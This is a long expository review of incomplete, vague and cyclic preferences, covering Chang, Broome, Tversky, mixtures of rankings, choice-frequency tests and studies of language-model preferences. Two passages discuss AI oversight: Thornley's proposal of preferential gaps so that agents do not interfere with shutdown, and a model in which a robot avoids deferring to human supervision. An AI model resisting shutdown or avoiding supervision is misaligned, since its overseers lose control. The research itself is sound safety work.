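For lotteries, u(X) is an expected utility. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if every function scores X at least as high as Y and at least one scores it higher. It is indifferent if every function gives X and Y the same score. If one function scores X higher and another scores Y higher, there is a gap.

In the holiday example, A scored 5 on rest and 0 on adventure, A+ scored 6 and 1, and B scored 0 and 5. A++, the seaside week with two extras, scores 7 and 2. Suppose the agent has two utility functions, one that counts rest double and one that counts adventure double.

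| Holiday | Rest counted double | Adventure counted double |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 |
| A+ | 13 | 8 |
| A++ | 16 | 11 |
| B | 5 | 10 |

Both functions rank A+ above A. They rank A and B differently, and also A+ and B, so adding the boat trip doesn't settle the choice. But both rank A++ above B, so adding the second extra does. The original holidaymaker still had a gap between A++ and B. That person in effect has one function for rest alone and one for adventure alone, and these rank options differently more often than the two in the table do. The more widely the functions differ, the larger the sweetening needed to remove a gap.

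Preferences represented in this way are always transitive, for the same reason as the holidaymaker's. Conversely, any transitive preferences over a finite list of options can be represented by some set of functions. The representation is a convenient way to describe gaps, but it yields no prediction beyond transitivity until the researcher limits the number or shape of the functions.

### Parity and vagueness

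Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument rules out the three usual relations (better, worse and equally good), but she denies that this makes the options incomparable. In her view they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

Chang compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Suppose neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that runs from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor whom Chang names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. If a small difference in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, we can work back up the series one sculptor at a time and conclude that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. The argument depends mostly on this claim about small differences. Someone who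 believes in incomparability has little reason to accept it, since on their view comparability must end somewhere along the series.

Parity and incomparability look much the same to an observer of choices, because in both cases the agent lacks a strict preference and a small sweetening of one option may not create one. Bales and colleagues treat the two as identical for their purposes. Both count as gaps in the sense used here.

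John Broome proposes instead that there is no definite fact about how the options compare, because "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy, and Chang grants that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

One of Chang's own versions of the argument shows why someone might suspect that vagueness explains these cases. It uses a series of law careers whose salaries rise a dollar at a time, from one that is worse than the clarinet career to one that is better. If a single dollar can't take a law career from worse to better, some career in the middle must be neither. It can't be equally good either, because adding fifty cents would then make it better and removing fifty cents would make it worse, yet those two careers differ by only a dollar.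 This closely resembles the ancient argument that no man is bald because removing one hair never makes a man bald. Chang recognises the resemblance but argues that the careers in the middle are not borderline cases.

Broome's main premise against incomparability is the "collapsing principle", which says that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then it is true that X is better than Y. Suppose the series of law careers contains a middle zone where neither the law career nor the clarinet career is better, and that the edges of this zone are vague. Near the upper edge, it is false that the clarinet career is better, and not quite false that the law career is better. By the principle, it is then true that the law career is better, which contradicts the assumption that the edge is vague. A zone of incomparability would therefore need sharp edges, which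 is hard to believe when the borders of "better" seem vague.

Several philosophers have attacked the principle. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls it dubious. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that it leads to a contradiction if there is even one borderline case of anything, and that it has nothing to apply to if there are none. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) propose a weaker version to escape such counterexamples. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, builds a formal model in which some comparisons are vague and others are incommensurable, which undercuts the idea that the two cannot coexist. But the vagueness view can survive without the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view by arguing that it explains most of the puzzling features of these cases.

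A set of utility functions can also describe vagueness. Each function then represents one admissible way of making "better" precise, and a comparison is definitely true only if it holds under all of them. In the table above, it is indefinite on this reading whether A is better than B, whereas the earlier reading left them unranked. Preferences are still complete on the vagueness reading, because every function ranks A against B. One is therefore at least as good as the other, although there is no fact about which. Choices between the holidays could be the same on either reading. The distinction matters more for arguments about rationality, since Gustafsson holds that the money-pump argument for transitivity works if preferences are complete but indeterminate and fails if they may be incomplete.

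### A definition in terms of choices

Defining gaps by behaviour avoids these questions about the nature of value. Elliott Thornley does this for artificial agents, as part of a proposal to stop them from resisting shutdown. On his definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose X and sometimes Y.

He then separates two ways of lacking a preference. The agent is indifferent between two options if every sweetening or souring of either one would produce a reliable choice. A souring makes an option worse by the agent's own preferences. The agent has a "preferential gap" if at least one sweetening or souring would not produce a reliable choice. Most people are indifferent between two envelopes that each contain three dollar bills, because they would reliably choose whichever envelope gained an extra bill. Many people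 have a preferential gap between being an accountant and being a clown at certain salaries, because a somewhat higher salary in one job would leave them still undecided.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a possible course of events up to the moment of shutdown. The proposal uses gaps rather than ties because of a version of the small-improvement argument. Let A be a long trajectory in which the agent earns $1, A+ an equally long one in which it earns $2, and B a shorter one. A useful agent prefers A+ to A. If its preferences were complete and transitive, it could be indifferent between B and at most one of the two, so it would have some preference about when it is shut down, and perhaps a reason to interfere with the shutdown. With a gap between every long and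 every short trajectory, it needn't have any such preference, however much it earns. These gaps would be much wider than the ones philosophers usually have in mind. Chang, for example, finds it hard to think of pairs where no improvement of a given kind would ever decide the comparison.

Under these definitions, an experimenter can establish a gap with a single sweetening that fails to decide the choice, but no finite number of successful sweetenings can establish a tie, because a smaller one might still fail.

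Thornley's definitions also classify some agents differently from the definitions based on weak preference. Suppose "reliably" means at least 99% of the time, and the agent follows a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 4.6 for an improved A. It chooses the improved A over the original 99% of the time, so the improvement is a sweetening. It chooses B over A 73% of the time, so it lacks a preference between them. It chooses the improved A over B about 97% of the time, which still isn't reliable. By Thornley's definition, this agent has a preferential gap between A and B, even though it ranks all three options on a single scale and fails to choose reliably only because its choices are noisy. The coffee drinker who can't taste small differences also has preferential gaps. Conversely, an agent that always chooses the mountains when it has no ranking counts as preferring them.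 This may be harmless for shutdown, where the question is what the agent will do, but it means that a preferential gap alone is not evidence that a ranking is missing.

### What forced answers do to an agent with gaps

Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and the human usually has to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this forced choice makes a rational person with several utility functions look as if she makes mistakes.

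They suppose that she has two utility functions, ν₁ and ν₂, and that when forced to choose, she combines them as wν₁ + (1 − w)ν₂. She intends to use the weight t, but the weight she actually uses varies a little from one choice to the next, with a standard deviation of about τ. Write d₁ for the advantage of x over y on ν₁, and d₂ for its advantage on ν₂. If τ is small, then approximately

P(x over y) = Φ( (t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

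This has the form of Thurstone's model, with the averaged utility as the score. An observer who assumes she has a single utility function would conclude that she applies it with errors. She would appear, in Benavoli and colleagues' terms, boundedly rational, like someone who is short of time or can't tell similar options apart.

The noise in the formula depends on the pair, however. Let ν₁ be rest and ν₂ adventure, and let the intended weight on rest be one half. A+ beats A by 1 on both scores, so she takes A+ whatever the weight. She chooses A and B equally often. She takes A+ over B whenever the weight on rest exceeds 0.4. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.05, this happens about 98% of the time, and the gap looks almost exactly like a tie. If every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely, it happens 60% of the time (calculated directly, because the spread is too wide for the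 approximation). So an agent with a gap, unlike one that tosses a coin, need not split evenly after a sweetening. How far the frequency moves depends on how much the weights vary.

When A and B split evenly, a single scale with equal noise for all options can't produce 100% for A+ over A and 60% for A+ over B, but a scale on which B's score is much noisier can. Offering her a choice between B and the improved mountain holiday, B+, would help distinguish that noisier scale from two utility functions. Suppose B+ scores 1 on rest and 6 on adventure, so that it improves on B as A+ improves on A. If independent noise in the scores of the mountain holidays explained the results, she would choose B+ over B only about 57% of the time. With two utility functions, she would choose B+ every time because it is better on both.

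Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that proposes an action and can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to a human, who may switch it off. If the robot is certain of what the human wants but believes she makes errors, deferring is never its best option. Requiring people to choose between options they can't compare could therefore lead a robot to avoid supervision by a perfectly rational person. The researchers prove that if people may instead report that two options are incomparable, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning that no other action is clearly better.

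The first result holds only if the robot has no uncertainty about the human's utility, and the same paper argues against building such a robot. When the robot is uncertain, deferring to the human can be the best option even if she makes errors. But the example shows what goes wrong when a researcher treats every reversal as a mistake. The robot measures her errors against an average of her two utility functions, but if she has a real gap in her preferences, neither answer was an error.

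Their alternative is to let the person keep both options when neither beats the other. In a simulation, they generated 100 choices of this kind from two known utility functions, and their learning method recovered the shape of both. The simulated chooser followed the rule that the method assumed, so the simulation doesn't test how people choose. It does show that a method can recover the shape of an agent's separate utility functions from its choices when the agent can say that it can't rank the options.

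## The view that preferences are cyclic, or a mixture of several rankings

Gaps are one possible cause of cyclic choices, but there are two others. The agent's preferences may really be cyclic, in which case it would give the same answers every time. Or it may have a complete and transitive ranking each time it chooses, but not always the same one.

### How a reasonable rule leads to a cycle

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a rule that produces cycles without the agent making any mistakes. The agent first compares two options on the attribute it cares about most. If they differ by more than a threshold, the agent chooses by that attribute. Otherwise, it chooses by a second attribute.

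Suppose a holidaymaker chooses the cheaper of two holidays unless their prices differ by $100 or less, in which case she chooses the one she would enjoy more. The seaside week with the boat trip, A+, costs $1,180, the plain seaside week, A, costs $1,090, and the mountain week, B, costs $1,000. She would enjoy A+ most and B least.

- A+ costs $90 more than A. She ignores the difference and takes A+.
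- A costs $90 more than B. She ignores the difference and takes A.
- A+ costs $180 more than B. She takes B because it is cheaper.

Tversky's example was an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that intelligence tests are not perfectly reliable. He hires the candidate with the higher score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. The threshold works as in Luce's semiorders, except that a second attribute breaks the ties, which can produce a cycle of strict preferences.

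An agent can choose in a cycle without ignoring any differences. Suppose the holidaymaker scores her enjoyment of A+, A and B at 3, 2 and 1, and takes every price difference into account, but large ones bother her disproportionately. She measures price differences in hundreds of dollars and squares them. A+ then beats A by 1 on enjoyment and loses by 0.81 on price, so she takes A+, and she takes A over B for the same reason. Between A+ and B, A+ wins by 2 on enjoyment but loses by 3.24 on price, so she takes B. Tversky proved that an agent who adds up differences in this way, over three or more attributes, is sure to be transitive only if every difference counts in proportion to its size.

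Cycles can also arise if people choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Suppose X pays $2, $4 or $9, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7, each with probability one third. X pays more than Y five times in nine, Y more than Z five times in nine, and Z more than X five times in nine. All three pay $5 on average, so someone who compared only averages would count them as tied. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) used a set of gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to detect people who choose this way.

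### Tversky's gambles

Tversky wanted to know whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles, and under what conditions. He made five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so e offered an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. He expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

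He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and mostly took e over a. Because he selected them this way, the results can show whether these eight people had cyclic preferences, but not how common such preferences are. They returned for five weekly sessions and chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. They had to choose one gamble each time.

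Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires these majority preferences to be transitive. Six of the eight students violated it, all in the direction he had predicted. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Tversky's tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five students at the 5% level, and rejected the threshold rule for only one.

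One student described the rule almost exactly, saying that he chose the larger prize when the gambles were similar and the higher probability of winning when they were very different. Tversky asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, and he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Tversky gave the preliminary test to 36 other students with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 showed the cyclic pattern, compared with 6 when he made the steps in probability larger and 8 when he made the steps in the prize smaller. We would expect this if people ignored differences in probability only when they fell below a threshold.

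In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. As before, he selected the participants, this time 15 of 36 students. He estimated a threshold for each and designed the profiles around it. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of triples. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, while the best-fitting transitive majorities predicted 19.9%. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. When Tversky explained the threshold rule to him, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

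### Three rankings that form a circle

A cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that the person ever had cyclic preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered the reason in 1785, in his work on voting. Suppose three friends are choosing between the seaside (A), the mountains (B) and a city (C):

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend | A | B | C |
| Second friend | B | C | A |
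| Third friend | C | A | B |

Two of the three friends prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though each friend's ranking is transitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the same thing can happen within one person. They imagine a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She explains that she always picks the nearer place, but she teaches in a different building each day of the week. Her ranking by distance is transitive every day, and the three rankings together form Condorcet's circle.

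They therefore replace Tversky's condition with a mixture of rankings. The person draws one of several transitive rankings at each choice and follows it without error. This model rules out many patterns. If someone's ranking puts x above y with probability p, and y above z with probability q, then both must hold with probability at least p + q − 1. Whenever both hold, x is above z. So

P(x over z) ≥ P(x over y) + P(y over z) − 1

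This is called the triangle inequality. For five options or fewer, a mixture of strict rankings can explain a set of forced-choice frequencies if and only if every triple of options satisfies it. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a second adviser who takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. Her majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings could produce these frequencies, because any mixture that matched the first two would take A over C at least 80% of the time.

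Sweetening makes the limit much tighter. An agent that always takes A+ over A must have A+ above A in every ranking it draws. Every ranking that puts A above B then also puts A+ above B, so the agent must choose A+ over B at least as often as it chooses A over B. The holidaymaker with the $100 threshold fails this test completely, since she always takes A over B and never takes A+ over B.

A mixture of rankings can explain a gap pattern as well as a cycle of majorities. Suppose someone has three holiday options, two seaside weeks (A+ and A) and a different holiday (B). She ranks them A+, A, B half the time and B, A+, A the other half. She always takes A+ over A, and chooses each option half the time in the other two pairs. An agent that has no ranking between B and either seaside week, and tosses a coin, would choose with exactly the same frequencies. The frequencies therefore don't reveal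 whether the person lacks a ranking between B and the seaside weeks or alternates between two rankings.

### What is left of Tversky's cycles

Tversky's statistical test was also flawed, because he did not use the special methods needed to test whether frequencies satisfy a set of inequalities when the best-fitting values lie on the edge of what the inequalities allow. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected the problem in 1985 and found only one significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity among the eight students. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson later compared several models by Bayesian methods and agreed with Tversky, but none of those models was a mixture of rankings.

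In the frequencies that Tversky published, six of the eight students violate the triangle inequality for at least one triple, though four of them by no more than 0.15. Student 6 always chose a over b and chose b over e 55% of the time, so a mixture of rankings would require choosing a over e at least 55% of the time. The student did so only 20% of the time, a shortfall of 0.35. Student 3 had a shortfall of the same size. If a student's true frequencies were exactly at the limit, a shortfall this large would occur by chance roughly once in a hundred times for a single inequality. But five gambles give 20 inequalities, so the probability of at least one such shortfall is higher.

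Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together. They reanalysed data from Tversky and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that violations occur at about the 5% rate that chance alone would produce. They also examined 107 data sets in which the choices came from groups of people. The choice frequencies violated the mixture model in 12 of these, and the violation was statistically significant in four.

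This shows that the data are compatible with transitive preferences, but it doesn't explain why the students would have had the necessary rankings. Someone who drew each of the rankings abcde, bcdea, cdeab, deabc and eabcd a fifth of the time would match all ten of the first student's frequencies to within 10 percentage points. Each of these rankings starts one gamble further along than the last. But it is hard to see why anyone would rank the gambles c, d, e, a, b, with the largest prize fourth. The adviser's rankings made sense because of where she taught. The natural rankings here are by prize and by probability. Someone who mixed only those two would choose the larger prize equally often in every pair, so they could not choose d over e 85% of the time and a over e 15% of the time.

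Defenders of cyclic preferences can also point out that the cycles are predictable. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications of Tversky's gambles. A simple model that adds up differences between attributes fitted most people's choices very well, and many people violated weak stochastic transitivity as the model predicted. Mixtures of rankings can also violate this condition, but a model that predicts where the cycles will occur has an advantage over one that only allows them.

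Researchers also disagree about when a person's ranking changes. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues, in which the person draws a ranking at random for each choice, with another way of analysing the data. In Condorcet's circle, a person who keeps one ranking for a whole session never gives cyclic answers to the three questions, but a person who draws a new ranking for each question does so with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. A person whose real preferences are cyclic, and who answers against them a third of the time, gives the same distribution of answers as the person who redraws. The frequency for each pair is two thirds in all three cases, so these frequencies alone cannot distinguish them.

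Repeating the questions within a session lets the experimenter separate slips from changes of mind. In his 2021 experiment, Birnbaum presented each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. He used a model with error rates for each person and each choice to estimate how often the person's underlying preferences were transitive and how often cyclic.

### Several rankings in one language model

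Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young applied the mixture idea to language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They tested seven models with publicly available weights on four tasks of 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice (a question from the Moral Machine, an online experiment), the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. Each option had a random letter as its label, and the model had to answer with one of the letters.

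They first tested whether a single ranking with common noise could explain the choices. Any such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity: if the agent takes x over y and y over z at least half the time, it must take x over z at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. GPT-OSS 20B violated this condition when it sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. They measured the average shortfall from the condition and compared it with the shortfall that sampling noise would produce if each choice frequency depended only on the difference between the two items' overall win rates.

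The single ranking failed in nearly every combination of model and task. To check that mixing prompts or positions had not caused this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, and the excess remained statistically significant in all of them. They did not repeat it with the letters held fixed, though randomising the letters makes a systematic effect unlikely. The excess varied greatly. It was a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

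This result counts against a single ranking whose noise is the same for every option. It doesn't rule out the version of Thurstone's model that Mazeika and colleagues used, because that model gives each outcome its own variance and can violate strong stochastic transitivity. The result also doesn't show that a mixture is the cause. An agent that always chooses A+ over A, but tosses a coin when comparing either with B, also violates strong stochastic transitivity, as does Tversky's threshold rule.

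Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. At each choice, the language model draws ranking k with probability π_k. With probability α_k, it then picks at random, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula for that ranking. The chance of choosing i over j under ranking k is therefore

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · B_k(i over j)

where B_k(i over j) is the Bradley–Terry probability. They added the random term because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases, or state that they are picking at random. But the term has the same value for every pair, so it can't identify the pairs for which a model has no preference.

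To summarise each fit, they calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads out. For example, the human answers to the Moral Machine split into three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number is 2.57.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
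| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

An asterisk marks a fit in which the estimation did not converge properly. Figures near 5 also need caution, because the model allowed at most five rankings and, in tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four faithfully but did less well with five. DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 is therefore best read as indicating several rankings.

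The largest group of human answers protected children and pregnant women, while the second protected doctors and executives at their expense. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled that of the largest human group (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B had two main rankings, and neither matched either human group. Averaging can hide such differences. Chawla and colleagues found pairs of models whose overall rankings were similar but whose component rankings disagreed.

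### Does the mixture explain the inconsistency?

The best evidence for the mixture is its predictions of held-out choices. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly held out all the choices for a fifth of the pairs and fitted the models to the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the held-out frequencies at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without the random term. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. Yet four of the seven models had an effective number above 2 on city populations, so extra rankings don't always add much predictive power.

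A mixture of rankings also leaves some of the inconsistency unexplained. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking on the Moral Machine, but its choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity by 0.033 more than noise would produce. OLMo 3 7B had one ranking on half-lives and an excess of 0.077, about the same as DeepSeek-R1 had on the Moral Machine with nearly five rankings. If several rankings were the main source of the violations, the models with one ranking should have shown little or no excess.

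Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible explanations for this gap. A model might compare options on several attributes, as in Tversky's theory, or the noise might be correlated across comparisons. They did not fit a model of attribute comparisons, and they acknowledge that their method can't separate correlated noise from several rankings. They also note that nothing outside the choices has confirmed the rankings they found. They claim that language models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about how the models work internally.

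The factual tasks raise a further problem for interpreting the components as different values. Cities have one correct order by population, so a model that knew it would need only one ranking. DeepSeek-R1's dominant ranking placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities, while other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning persistent errors about particular items. They interpret the components on jokes and moral dilemmas as coherent systems of value, but the statistical pattern is the same as on the factual tasks. On a moral task, a model could just as well be confused about what a word like "executive" implies for the question, so several rankings are not enough to show several moral outlooks.

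Questions of urgency mix facts and values. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, asked three small language models which of two households was more vulnerable to further homelessness, and which of two emergency patients to treat first. Kendall's coefficient of consistency ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93. With hundreds of cases, this means roughly 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. The prompts allowed the answer "Tie", but the coefficient requires a winner in every pair.

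Cycles did not make the final rankings unstable. Qwen 2.5 7B had the most cycles in three of the four groups of cases, yet its rankings were the most similar when the researchers repeated the procedure with a new sample of pairs. Pokharel and colleagues also found that the rate of cycles stayed flat as they included more cases. They took this as evidence against Bradley–Terry noise, because in their simulations of that model the rate fell as the list grew. But each item added to the simulations widened the range of scores, whereas the smaller lists of real cases were random samples from the full list. A random sample has the same expected share of cyclic triples as the list it comes from, whatever causes the cycles, so we can't tell from the flat rate whether the cause is noise, gaps or cyclic preferences.

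Even an exact count of cycles is a poor measure of how far an agent is from having a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that, with one exception, prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101. Its preferences contain one cycle of three numbers if the exception is that it prefers 0 to 2, but 100 such cycles if the exception is that it prefers 0 to 101.

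## What repeated pairwise choices can and cannot separate

A count of cycles ignores how often the agent makes each choice. An experimenter who offers every pair many times can use the choice frequencies instead. Researchers commonly test whether these frequencies meet three conditions. They can infer some causes of inconsistent choices from which conditions fail, but a missing preference and a mixture of rankings can produce exactly the same frequencies.

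### Three conditions on choice frequencies

Let p(X,Y) be the share of forced choices in which the agent takes X over Y, so p(Y,X) = 1 − p(X,Y). The conditions apply to any three options.

- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** if p(X,Y) and p(Y,Z) are both at least 1/2, then p(X,Z) is at least as large as the larger of them.
- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if p(X,Y) and p(Y,Z) are both above 1/2, then p(X,Z) is above 1/2 as well. A majority cycle breaks this condition.
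- **The triangle inequality:** p(X,Y) + p(Y,Z) + p(Z,X) ≤ 2. This is the limit on mixtures of rankings from the previous section, rearranged.

The table applies them to four agents choosing between the seaside week (A), the same week with a boat trip (A+) and the mountain week (B). The verdicts are derived from the definitions, not taken from a published result.

| Agent | p(A+,A) | p(A,B) | p(B,A+) | Sum | Strong | Weak | Triangle |
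|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking with common noise | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.52 | holds | holds | holds |
| Gap, settled by coin toss | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | fails | holds | holds |
| Condorcet's mixture | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | fails | fails | holds |
| True cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | fails | fails | fails |

An agent with one ranking and the same noise for every option always satisfies the strong condition. If X scores at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X's lead over Z is at least as large as either X's lead over Y or Y's lead over Z, and a larger lead means a higher frequency. The strong condition also implies the other two, since it rules out majority cycles and guarantees the triangle inequality. The sum from X to Y to Z and back is p(X,Y) + p(Y,Z) + 1 − p(X,Z), which can't exceed 2 because the strong condition makes p(X,Z) at least as large as each of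 the other two frequencies. In the opposite direction, two of the three frequencies are at most 1/2, so the sum can't exceed 2 either.

Rejecting the strong condition doesn't show that an agent's preferences are cyclic, because the agent with the gap has transitive preferences and fails it too. The size of the failure doesn't reveal a cycle either. With the gap, the frequency of choosing A+ over B is 0.5 below what the strong condition requires, but with Condorcet's mixture, whose majorities form a cycle, it is only 0.33 below.

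The wording of the weak condition matters when choices split evenly. Regenwetter and colleagues apply it whenever the first two frequencies are at least 1/2. An agent with the gap fails that version, because it chooses A over B in half the trials and B over A+ in half, but never A over A+. The version above counts only strict majorities, as Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) do in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*. The two versions agree if the coin is slightly biased. An agent that takes the seaside in 51% of the undecided trials satisfies both and still breaks the strong condition.

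*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that neither the weak condition nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Condorcet's mixture satisfies only the triangle inequality. The adviser who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time, satisfies only the weak condition, since 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Among 26 participants from two experiments with gambles, Ok and Tserenjigmid found four whose choice frequencies, like Condorcet's mixture, broke weak stochastic transitivity but were consistent with a random utility model.

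In the table, Condorcet's mixture consists of the rankings A+ A B, A B A+ and B A+ A. The second ranking puts the plain seaside week above the one with the boat trip, so this agent doesn't always want the boat trip. A mixture of rankings that all put A+ above A can't produce a majority cycle, so a researcher looking for cyclic preferences should include a sweetening that the agent reliably accepts.

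The triangle test can also fail to detect cyclic preferences. If the agent answers against its preferences with probability e on each trial, the sum is 3(1 − e), which exceeds 2 only when e is below one third.

### Majority cycles that come from a gap

Sampling error produces many false majority cycles when an agent has a preference gap. Suppose an experimenter offers each pair 20 times. The agent always takes A+ over A, but has a gap between B and each of the other two, and chooses either option half the time. The probability that it takes A over B in more than half the trials is 0.41, and so is the probability that it takes B over A+ in more than half. A majority cycle therefore appears in about 17% of experiments. With more trials, this figure rises towards 25%, because exact ties in the count become rarer.

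Regenwetter and colleagues warn that tests of weak stochastic transitivity can have very high false-positive rates when choices are close to even and samples are small. Resampling doesn't solve this problem. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* studied a nematode worm's choices between odours. It redrew each set of three choice frequencies 10,000 times from their estimated errors and recorded how often each degree of transitivity came up. If a worm had the gap pattern and the two even splits were estimated at exactly 1/2, this method would class a quarter of the redraws as fully intransitive.

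A more powerful test looks for a cyclic component in the whole set of comparisons. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, designed one for graded answers, which record by how much one option beats another. They fit one score to each option and sum the squared differences between the observed and predicted margins. In a simulation with 30 options, ten comparisons per pair and two overlapping cycles, their test detected the cycles 81.8% of the time, while Kendall and Babington Smith's count of circles detected them 7.8% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* adapted Singh and Davidov's work to test whether one ranking with common noise could explain language models' choices.

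With enough data, however, the test would find a cyclic component even in an agent whose preferences contain no cycle, such as the one in the gap row. Subtracting 1/2 from each frequency in that row gives margins of 0.5 for A+ over A and zero for the other two pairs. Margins that were differences between scores would add up to zero around the circle, but these add up to 0.5, so the cyclic component is 1/6 for each pair. The rest fits scores of 1/6 for A+, 0 for B and −1/6 for A. In both comparisons with B, the cyclic component and the difference in scores cancel, leaving an even split.

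Singh and Davidov note that a cyclic component makes intransitivity likely but doesn't guarantee it, because differences in scores may outweigh that component. They also describe a version for yes-or-no choices that performed well in early trials, though they don't consider it fully satisfactory. Either version needs comparisons that form a loop. An experimenter who compares A+ with A and A with B, but never A+ with B, can't detect a cyclic component, because one set of scores will always fit.

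### Sweetening both sides

As an earlier example showed, an agent with one ranking can appear to have a gap if B's score is much noisier than the others, and offering B+, the improved mountain week, helps to reveal the ranking. Suppose the scores for A and B both average 0 and the score for A+ averages 1. The noise follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the seaside weeks and 10 for B. The agent then chooses A+ over A 99% of the time, A over B 50% of the time and A+ over B 54% of the time. Hundreds of trials might not be enough to distinguish this agent from one with a gap.

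If B+ has an average score of 1 and its noise is as large as B's but independent of it, the agent chooses B+ over B only 53% of the time, whereas an agent with a gap chooses B+ every time.

| Agent | A+ over A | B+ over B | A over B | A+ over B | A over B+ | A+ over B+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B tied, equal improvements | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gap between seaside and mountains | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
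| B and B+ noisy separately | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
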